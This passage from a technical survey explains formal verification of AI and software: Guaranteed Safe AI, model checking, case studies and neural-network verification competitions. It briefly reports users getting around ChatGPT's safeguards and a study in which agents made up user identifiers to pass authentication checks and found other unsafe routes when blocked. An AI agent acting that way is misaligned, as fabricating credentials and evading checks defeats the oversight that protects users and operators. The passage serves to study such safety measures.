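Checking this property would expose the late-braking camera network if *G* generates realistic images. Of the four properties, it is the closest to what people want because it refers to pedestrians, but it omits every scene that *G* cannot generate. If *G* was trained on daylight photographs of people on foot, the property could hold even though the network misses a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

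### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious response to these gaps is to write requirements about the world itself and to model the world well enough to prove them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors, define a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
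- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

These match the *E*, Φ and verifier of the braking example, except that *E* now covers everything relevant to the specification that the system might affect. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such a guarantee necessary because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

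"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 (none) to level 5. A trained black-box simulator is level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are level 3, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws are level 4. At level 5 no model is needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds. The paper ranks safety specifications separately, from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. The 5-metre property is at level 3 of this second scale, with other hand-written specifications for limited properties.

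Specifying behaviour around pedestrians would require Level 4, where the specification is a logical formula and neural networks define some of its terms. For example, "the distance to any pedestrian exceeds 5 metres" becomes precise once a second network determines what counts as a pedestrian. The proof would then show that the car's network matches the second one closely enough, but both could miss the same person if they were trained on similar photographs.

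Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become hard to write for general-purpose systems. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. "Harm" also has borderline cases on which people disagree. They suggest using simpler proxies for such terms, which means relying on surrogate properties again.

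They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the real system should meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. With ε at one in a thousand, the formula guarantees a probability of only 37 per cent over that time. Reaching 99.9 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, which is the kind of evidence the approach was meant to improve on.

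They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so if AI can become that dangerous, accurate models must be possible. That seems plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no human can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to include people. They propose specifying a set of possible human behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. For the braking car, a set wide enough to be safe would include the sudden obstacle 20 metres ahead that makes Φ false for every network.

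Their last and most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Critics and narrower proposals

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal methods as one part of a portfolio but thinks that many papers claim too much for them. He objects that Guaranteed Safe AI shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather ask directly which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't occur. He also thinks that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large for verifiers to handle usefully, and that the properties suited to verifiers, such as token probabilities lying between 0 and 1, are not the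 ones people care about.

Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among the 17 authors. As he describes it, machines that synthesise DNA would have to prove that the DNA is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point in a footnote, where they write that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

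Supporters of the idea propose a narrower requirement, that the DNA synthesis machine refuse any sequence without a regulator's digital signature. Engineers can state this precisely and might prove that the machine's hardware and software meet it. A committee would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, so the provable property is again a surrogate for safety, although a very useful one if it stops people with a few thousand dollars from obtaining smallpox.

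Optimists often cite bridges as an example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. A proof checker could confirm that a new design follows the engineers' rules, but people wrote those rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system that searches for the cheapest design the rules allow, or for a hidden weakness, could follow every rule and still produce a bad bridge. Gaps between the written rules and their intent matter more as systems get better at optimising.

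In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes deploying only ordinary code, with no learned component. Powerful neural networks would discover algorithms, write them as code and prove that the code meets a specification written by a human. Tegmark reports that AI systems now succeed in 96 per cent of cases at proving that existing code meets its specification, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the AI has to write both the code and the proof, the success rate is 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. All these tests start from a finished specification, so they do not measure how hard it is to write one for a task such as recognising pedestrians.

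*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers, discusses "guaranteed safety by design" and illustrates its limit. In its example, a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. The Consensus treats guaranteed safety as a research direction and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

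Recognising a pedestrian, like recognising one's mother, is much harder to specify than steering a rocket. Hatfield-Dodds likewise expects that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that someone will have to deal with the risks of the machine learning that remains. Tegmark's proposal could reduce the number of tasks that need a learned component, but it gives no specification for the tasks that still need one.

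### ARIA's turn towards software

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

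The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. He thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, though the first-round projects continue.

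Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that it changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million reserved for machine learning went into open-source tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million. ARIA accepts further proposals in quarterly batches but expects to fund only a few. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

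None of the stated reasons is a finding that world models cannot work, and the theory projects still aim to cover physical systems with neural controllers. But the demonstrations have moved towards software, where requirements are far easier to state than they are for a street. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. She also lists an open problem that critics of guaranteed safety have raised, which is how to give a regulator who receives a proof good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use.

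### Translating requirements into logic

If AI systems can write proofs, they might also translate plain-language requirements into specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and controlling agents (systems in which a language model chooses the actions). It found that leading models produce grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time, but that translations often get the meaning wrong.

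The clearest figures on whether formal translations preserve meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. A program then checks whether each translation is equivalent to a correct version. Without special training, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases but correct PDDL in only 24.8 per cent. The best model trained for the task wrote correct PDDL in 34.2 per cent.

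GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better. The benchmark also covers planning problems, which are not the same as safety requirements. Dantas and colleagues themselves give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the type of error, which a grammar checker cannot detect. Take the requirement "whenever an obstacle appears, the car brakes". A plausible translation is

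□ (*obstacle* → ◇ *brake*)

where ◇ means "at some future time". The formula is valid, and a car that hits the obstacle and brakes a minute later satisfies it. Adding a deadline of 0.2 seconds repairs that fault, but the car may still release the brake a moment afterwards. A model checker would report no violation in either case.

Some tools reduce such errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into simpler parts. Neither method guarantees that the formula means what the user intended. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

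A correct formula can also cover too little. Many tools for controlling agents check one action at a time as a surrogate for checking whether the whole task is completed safely. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, the checks blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. This was partly because agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. The remaining tasks also include those that an agent failed to finish, and nobody has yet replicated the study.

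## How model checking works and why the state space grows too large

Once an engineer has rounded the braking car's distance and speed to whole numbers, a model checker can examine the car with a simple search. The checker keeps a set of visited states and a list of states still to explore:

1. It puts every permitted starting state into both.
2. It takes a state off the list and tests whether that state violates the property.
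3. If not, it computes the state's successors, which are all the states the system could be in one step later. There can be several, because a pedestrian may walk on or stand still.
4. It discards the successors it has already visited, adds the others to the set and the list, and records which state each one came from.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds a violation or the list is empty.

When the checker finds a violation, it follows its records back to a starting state. That chain of states is the counterexample, which an engineer can replay to find the fault. If the checker empties its list of states to explore without finding a violation, no reachable state violates the property. This result covers runs of any length, because a longer run can only return to states the checker has already visited.

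*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026) describes this search in a toolset that researchers have developed for about 30 years. Their first realistic model had 74 states, and exploring it initially took many hours. On suitable models, the tools now generate more than 100,000 states per second.

### Ten components with 20 states each

Suppose a system has ten components that can each be in 20 states, giving 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, joint states. At 100 bytes per state, storing the visited states takes about a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), and at 100,000 states per second, the search takes more than three years. An eleventh component multiplies both figures by 20, to 20 petabytes and 65 years. These are upper limits, since components that coordinate never reach many of the combinations.

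The braking car has the same problem, even with no camera in the model. If the model tracks several vehicles ahead, each with its own distance and speed, every vehicle multiplies the number of states by 4,141. Two vehicles give 17 million states, which take about three minutes to check. Three vehicles take eight days, and four take 93 years.

Better engineering helps by a constant factor. *The fast and the capacious*, for example, describes a tool that runs the search on several graphics processors and compresses the states by storing them as trees. But a tool that is 20 times as fast and uses a twentieth of the memory can handle only one more 20-state component.

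The annual Model Checking Contest shows what current tools can do. In June 2026, six tools worked on 1,953 instances of 147 models, with 16 gigabytes of memory and at most an hour per run. Some tasks were to count the reachable states, and others were to decide whether a formula holds. *Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools together computed 79 per cent of the values. The memory and time limits were modest, so the tools would probably compute some of the rest on larger computers.

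### Ways to shrink the search without losing the guarantee

Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a formula instead of listing its members. The condition "the distance exceeds 5 metres" is equally short whether it describes a hundred states or 10¹⁰⁰. The usual data structure is a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions about the bits of a state in which identical parts appear only once. The checker can then compute the successors of a whole set in one operation.

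This works if the sets are regular enough to have small diagrams, which often depends on the order of the questions. Take the set of states in which two 32-bit numbers are equal. A diagram that alternates between the bits of the two numbers has fewer than 100 nodes. If it goes through all the bits of one number first, it needs a separate node for each of that number's 2³² possible values, which is more than four billion nodes. The size of the diagrams, rather than the number of states, is therefore the limit. The largest sets of states in the experiments of *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) had diagrams of about 34 million nodes.

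Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different orderings of the same steps when the order makes no difference. If ten components each take one step that does not affect the others, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 states. All the orders end in the same state, so the checker can follow just one, which passes through 11 states. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the property being checked does not depend on their order. *GPUMC* (2025) uses this technique to check programs for graphics processors. It found errors in another checker's benchmarks that the other checker, which searches only up to a set bound, had missed. A car has fewer independent steps, because braking changes the next camera image, which then affects the braking.

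Many systems also contain copies of the same component. A checker can then discard a state if it has already explored an equivalent one, as *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions* (2009) explains. If the ten 20-state components are interchangeable, the checker only needs to track how many of them are in each state, which reduces 10¹³ states to about 20 million. This reduction isn't possible if the components differ, as a camera, a controller and a vehicle do.

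Abstraction merges states that differ in details the property may not depend on. Suppose the car always starts more than 50 metres from the obstacle, at no more than 20 metres per second, and brakes fully from there. An engineer drops the speed from the model and keeps three bands of distance: above 50 metres, from 5 to 50, and 5 or less. The abstract car can move through all three bands, so the checker reports a violation. The tool then tries to replay this counterexample on the original model and fails, because the car in that model stops with at least 25 metres to spare.

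The failed replay shows that the abstraction was too coarse, so the tool adds a distinction and checks again. Here it only needs to add whether *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) > 5, the condition from the short proof about the car. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published this loop in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and researchers still extend it. For example, *Multi-Threaded Software Model Checking via Parallel Trace Abstraction Refinement* (2025) runs it on several processor threads. A proof about the abstract model also holds for the original as long as the abstract model allows everything the original can do. The method saves work only if a few distinctions are enough, and on a model with infinitely many states it may never stop refining.

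### Bounded search and sampling

*A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) defines bounded model checking as checking only whether a violation can occur in *k* or fewer steps. AWS used this method for the proofs about its C library. A tool translates the check into one large logical formula and gives it to a solver. This works well for finding faults that appear early. If the solver finds none, the result does not rule out a violation at step *k* + 1 unless somebody also shows that *k* steps are enough to reach every state. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, *k* = 50 covers five seconds of driving.

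Statistical model checking simulates random runs and estimates how often the property fails. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) describes this as trading accuracy for feasibility. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many states the model has. The engineer must assume a probability for every event in the environment, and the estimate is only as accurate as those probabilities.

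Confirming that failures are rare also takes far more runs. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) reports that certification standards call for an aircraft failure rate of about one per billion hours. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence by simulation alone, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Checking the components separately would avoid the multiplication altogether. A component rarely has the desired property by itself, so assume-guarantee reasoning makes its dependence on the others explicit. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩ for "*M* guarantees *P* in every environment that satisfies *A*", and *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ for the two components running together. The basic rule is:

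if ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩.

For the braking car, let *M*₁ be the controller and the vehicle, and let *M*₂ be the camera and the network. *P* is the 5-metre property, and *A* is the assumption that the network reports every obstacle by the time it is 31 metres away. At 20 metres per second, the controller then has one metre, or a twentieth of a second, to react. An engineer can prove ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ without examining the network. The other premise, ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, is the requirement about streets and pictures, which nobody can yet state in terms of pixels.

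The rule also fails if *M*₂ meets *A* only because *M*₁ meets its own guarantee. The proof for each component could then rely on the other's guarantee, and this circular argument would prove properties that neither component has. Valid circular rules exist, but they require each component to meet its guarantee at every step as long as the other has met its own at all earlier steps. An assumption can also hold for each component in tests even though the components depend on each other in a way it doesn't capture.

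The main difficulty is finding *A*. If *A* is too weak, *P* does not follow, and if it is too strong, *M*₂ does not satisfy it. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for inventing model checking, wrote in 2018 that intensive research had not produced an automated method of this kind that needs only a reasonable amount of computation. Engineers can still supply the assumptions by hand.

### Gaps in a restaurant's payment system

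Model checking works best when a few components interact in many possible orders. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) applied it to the payment software of his restaurant. The cash register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix must agree on whether a customer has paid. The register cannot communicate directly with the terminal, so it requests the status from Finix every two seconds.

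One property in the model, that no charge gets lost, forbids any state in which Finix has charged the customer, the register shows the payment as declined or cancelled, and the register has kept neither a payment record nor a note that would let it find the charge later. Each version of the model had only 43 to 103 reachable states, so the model checker TLC explored them all in under a second. All the properties held when the model allowed only the failures that the code was designed to handle. Dubray then enabled five other kinds of failure one at a time, and each produced a counterexample of six to nine steps.

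The audit found seven gaps in the handling of failures. Counterexamples isolated five, and the test software exposed the other two. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels a payment while the request for it is still on its way to Finix. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, so when the request arrives, the customer can still tap a card and be charged by Finix. The register shows the sale as cancelled and has no record of the charge. Dubray reproduced this with the real code and a program that imitates Finix.

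He also checked the patch. With all five failures enabled, TLC found that it could mark an order as paid after the customer's bank had approved only part of the amount. A revised patch passed a search of 376 states.

These tiny numbers depend heavily on the choice of model. Dubray kept only the facts that affect a payment's outcome, for example two possible amounts where a real till has thousands. His first model covered a single payment attempt, so it could not include a double charge. A later model with two attempts did include one, and it revealed another gap.

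One test against Finix's test server exposed an error that the model checker could not find. The code expected the answer to a duplicate request in a format that Finix does not use, so a recovery procedure could never run. The emulator contained the same misreading, so its responses had always matched what the code expected. Dubray is also auditing his own system, and Claude models wrote the payment code, the formal models and the patch. It is easy to check the counterexamples independently, but hard to check the claim that the environment model is complete.

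### Microsoft's consensus protocol

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which Microsoft uses in its cloud services, keeps identical copies of a transaction log on several computers, called nodes. The nodes elect a leader for each term, and no term may have two leaders. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this protocol with 13 variables and 17 kinds of step. The work found six serious bugs in software Microsoft was already running, before any customer reported a problem.

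An exhaustive search found one of the six bugs after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. The bug affected elections held while operators were replacing nodes. The rules require a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one, but the code required only a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose nodes A, B and C are handing over to D, E and F. D could win with votes from A, D, E and F, four of the six nodes. B, which has not yet received the change, could win the same term with votes from B and C, two of the old three, leaving CCF with two leaders.

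The operators had always added or removed one node at a time, and the bug did no harm under that policy, so a test based on normal use would have passed.

Howard and colleagues found the other five bugs through random simulation of the model, close comparison of the model with the code, and trace validation, which checks whether logs from real test runs match behaviour the model permits. One counterexample from simulation was 34 states long, so a bounded search of 30 steps would have missed it. In the test that reproduced another bug, the fault appeared after 305 events.

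Their exhaustive searches covered about 10⁸ states, and only after they had limited the number of terms, client requests and membership changes. Even these limited searches were usually too slow to run whenever a developer changed the code, so they used simulation instead. The mCRL2 developers dealt with a similar limit by first model checking an algorithm for a few parallel processes and later proving it by hand for any number.

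### Open environments

CCF's model can list every outside event that affects the protocol, such as a lost message or a stopped node. Sifakis argues that such lists become impossible as systems become more open to their surroundings. A model can be used to show that a system survives a critical event only if someone has included that event, and he expects the number of potentially critical events to explode as systems grow more complex and open. Aircraft designers analyse the dangerous situations they can foresee and leave the rest to the pilots. A self-driving car has no pilot to handle the unforeseen situations, and its surroundings change far more than an aircraft's.

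Thirty road events that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, even before considering their timing. Symbolic storage or abstraction may reduce this number. A separate difficulty is that the model may leave out an event because nobody listed it. None of the remedies for state explosion helps with that, because they all start from a finished model.

Sifakis gives no measurements for his argument, but the payment study supports his point about omitted events. Although the study involved only three participants, Dubray's first list of failures left out crashes, outdated replies and repeated attempts. He found them by checking how each message on every channel could go wrong. This method is practical for a few channels with known message types but much harder to apply to a street.

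Engineers can prove limited properties of a trained network, such as the ten for ACAS Xu, so the same paper goes too far when it claims that machine learning techniques cannot be verified, because their developers do not start from requirements. The proven properties still fall well short of a requirement like "yield to pedestrians", one of 28 skills for self-driving cars in a list that Sifakis reproduces. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, agreed that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for tools to check.

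Sifakis concludes that designers should stop trying to guarantee everything in advance and should add controllers that monitor the running system and correct it when something goes wrong. Such a controller still has to detect the problem, which in a car again depends on perception.

### Infeasible and undecidable problems

A search that would take 65 years is infeasible, but it would eventually end with the right answer. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. Most of the obstacles to verifying a trained network come from infeasibility, though people sometimes cite undecidability to argue that nobody can verify AI systems.

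Rice's theorem shows that no tool can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a tool could always decide whether a program ever outputs "release the brake". For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that runs *Q* silently and then outputs "release the brake". The tool's answer for the new program would reveal whether *Q* ever finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can decide for all programs.

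The theorem does not apply to a fixed feed-forward network, such as the braking car's classifier, because the network performs the same limited number of operations on every input and so always finishes. On a real chip it also has finitely many inputs, so verifying it is decidable, although the car's camera can produce far too many pictures for a tool to try them all. The theorem becomes relevant again when a network controls a program with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, which makes the problem decidable but still enormous.

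Hybrid systems combine software with continuous physical quantities. The basic question of whether such a system can reach a given unsafe state can be undecidable even if the software is tiny. An algorithm can always answer it for timed automata, which are finite programs with clocks that all run at the same rate and that the program can reset or compare with whole numbers. In general, the question becomes undecidable if even one clock can also pause like a stopwatch. More realistic models of motion, in which speeds depend on each other, are harder still.

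Proofs about individual members of a class are still possible when the class as a whole is undecidable, as the short proof about the braking car shows. Engineers can also make many of these questions decidable by limiting the number of time steps, as tools for a network in the loop often do.

### A claimed limit from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan encodes one decision of an AI system as a string *x* containing the input, the output and the policy, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy". His theorem is that, for any sound formal system and all sufficiently large *n*, there is no proof of any statement of the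 form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

If a proof of *K*(*x*) > *n* existed for some *x*, a program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output the *x* in it. That program would be short, since it would contain little more than the rules of the formal system and the number *n*. So *x* would have a short description, which contradicts *K*(*x*) > *n*.

This is correct, but it does not depend on the compliance part. Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove *K*(*x*) > *n* for large *n*, and joining any other claim to an unprovable one gives another unprovable statement. Hasan then concludes, about *P*(*x*) alone, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. That does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a decision complies without proving anything about its complexity.

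A simple counterexample to the corollary is a policy under which a string complies if its first bit is 1. Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them are as complex as strings of their length can be. A verifier can still certify any compliant string by reading one bit. Hasan's own example of a minimum stopping distance is also easy to check if the input contains the distance and speed, because the check takes only a little arithmetic however complicated the rest of the scene is.

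Hasan recommends that each decision come with a proof of compliance for a checker to confirm. But he defines a verifier as such a checker, so if some compliant decisions had no proof, his remedy would fail for them too. Some policies do have cases that no fixed formal system can settle, such as "this code will never delete a file" when the code may be any program. These cases arise for the same reason that Rice's theorem holds, and they can involve quite short programs.

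## What can be proved about a neural network on its own

The camera network in the braking car is a fixed function, so a verifier can prove properties of it without a model of the brakes or the road. The property to prove is that every input in one set gives an output in another set. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, which is an input in the first set whose output falls outside the second. If a verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

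Local robustness fits this form once the network has an extra layer. Suppose the network labels a picture *x*₀ "obstacle". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds a layer that subtracts each other label's score from the score of "obstacle". The label stays the same as long as every difference is positive, so the verifier only needs a lower limit on each difference over all pictures within ε of *x*₀.

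### Bounding and splitting

Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU units, because each of them can be on (it returns its input unchanged) or off (it returns zero). A very small example is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1.

This is the absolute value of *x*, so its true maximum is 1. Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each unit separately. It puts both units between 0 and 1 and so gives an upper limit of 2. This limit is too high for the same reason as in Bollig's maximum network.

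Splitting on the sign of *x* recovers the true maximum. If *x* is at least 0, the first unit returns *x* and the second returns 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the units swap roles and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so 1 is a proven upper limit.

Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Over this range, ReLU(*x*) always lies between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−*x*) lies between −*x*/2 and −*x*/2 + 1/2. Adding these bounds cancels the *x* terms and gives 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1, which is exact. Some tools store such bounds as a zonotope, which *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines as the set of all points *A*ν + *a*, where *a* is the centre, *A* is a table of coefficients, and each entry of ν ranges from −1 to 1. Two units can share an entry of ν, which records their common dependence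 on *x*.

In a deep network, the gaps between these straight lines and the true function build up from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) reports that the resulting bounds can be far too wide, but that they work well in practice. When the bounds are too wide to prove the property, the tool uses a method called branch and bound. It splits an input range or an undecided ReLU unit into two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

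In the worst case, *n* undecided units lead to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But most units are always on or always off within a small input region. If *x* ranges only from 0.2 to 1 in the example above, neither unit needs a split. With good bounds, the tool can also settle many cases long before it has split every undecided unit.

### What NP-completeness implies

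As Szász and colleagues note, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists when verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". No known algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly in every case.

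A benchmark called SAT ReLU makes this connection concrete by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its general design, and one way to build such a network is as follows. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

returns 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The verifier may also try values between 0 and 1, so each variable needs two further units to rule these out. For example, ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these terms. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that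 was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow. It does not show how common hard networks are or whether training tends to produce them, so only experiments can show how far verifiers get on the networks people use. NP-completeness also does not limit incomplete tools. Calculating interval bounds, for instance, takes only a few times as long as running the network. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, yet four tools solved all 100 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

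### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In 2026, 13 tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The table shows results for seven of the tools. "Wrong" includes cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply a valid one.

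| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the instances. It adjusts the slopes of linear bounds to make them as tight as possible, and combines them with branch and bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, which uses similar bounds without branching, solved 46 per cent. Vibecheck came second, although Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote it in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

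The 94 per cent applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to the questions engineers have in general. The teams that enter the competition also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones go into the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. However, it removed instances from several of these because simple bounds already solved them, so the remaining instances are harder than average. Many of the solved instances have counterexamples, so the tools disproved the property.

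Still, the tools have improved a lot. Some of the 186 ACAS Xu instances originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's description of a new way of discarding cases that can more than halve the running time of some stability proofs.

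The benchmark closest to the braking car joins two networks, one that generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance and one that estimates the distance from that image. This is another use of the generative-model surrogate, which reduces the input to five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the given distance. Of 21 instances, the two leading tools each proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. In another benchmark, the networks recognise German traffic signs and store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of that benchmark's 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

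### Why size alone is a poor measure

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties about it. This does not mean the verifier could prove similar properties of most smaller networks. The properties allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values in a picture. If only one pixel can change, the verifier has at most three unknown inputs, one for each colour, however many parameters the network has. Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value may change, so the result gives little idea of how large a disturbance the tools could handle.

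Another benchmark uses a network with only 275 parameters and is much harder for most tools. It tests whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable across a whole region of states. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but the next-best tool solved only nine.

Vision transformers process pictures with attention, which multiplies together values calculated from the input. Linear bounds handle such products less well than ReLU units. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps. The two networks have about 70,000 parameters each, roughly one two-thousandth as many as VGG16, and classify only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly. Each pixel value may change by 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. The designers had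 already removed pictures for which simple bounds gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample, so the success rate on unselected pictures could be quite different.

Rewriting a network can make a proof harder without changing what the network computes. Any number *t* equals ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*), so replacing a value in the network with this expression adds two units and leaves every output the same. If *t* can be positive or negative, both units are undecided and the verifier may have to split on them. The ReluSplitter benchmark creates hard instances by rewriting networks so that fewer units are always on or always off.

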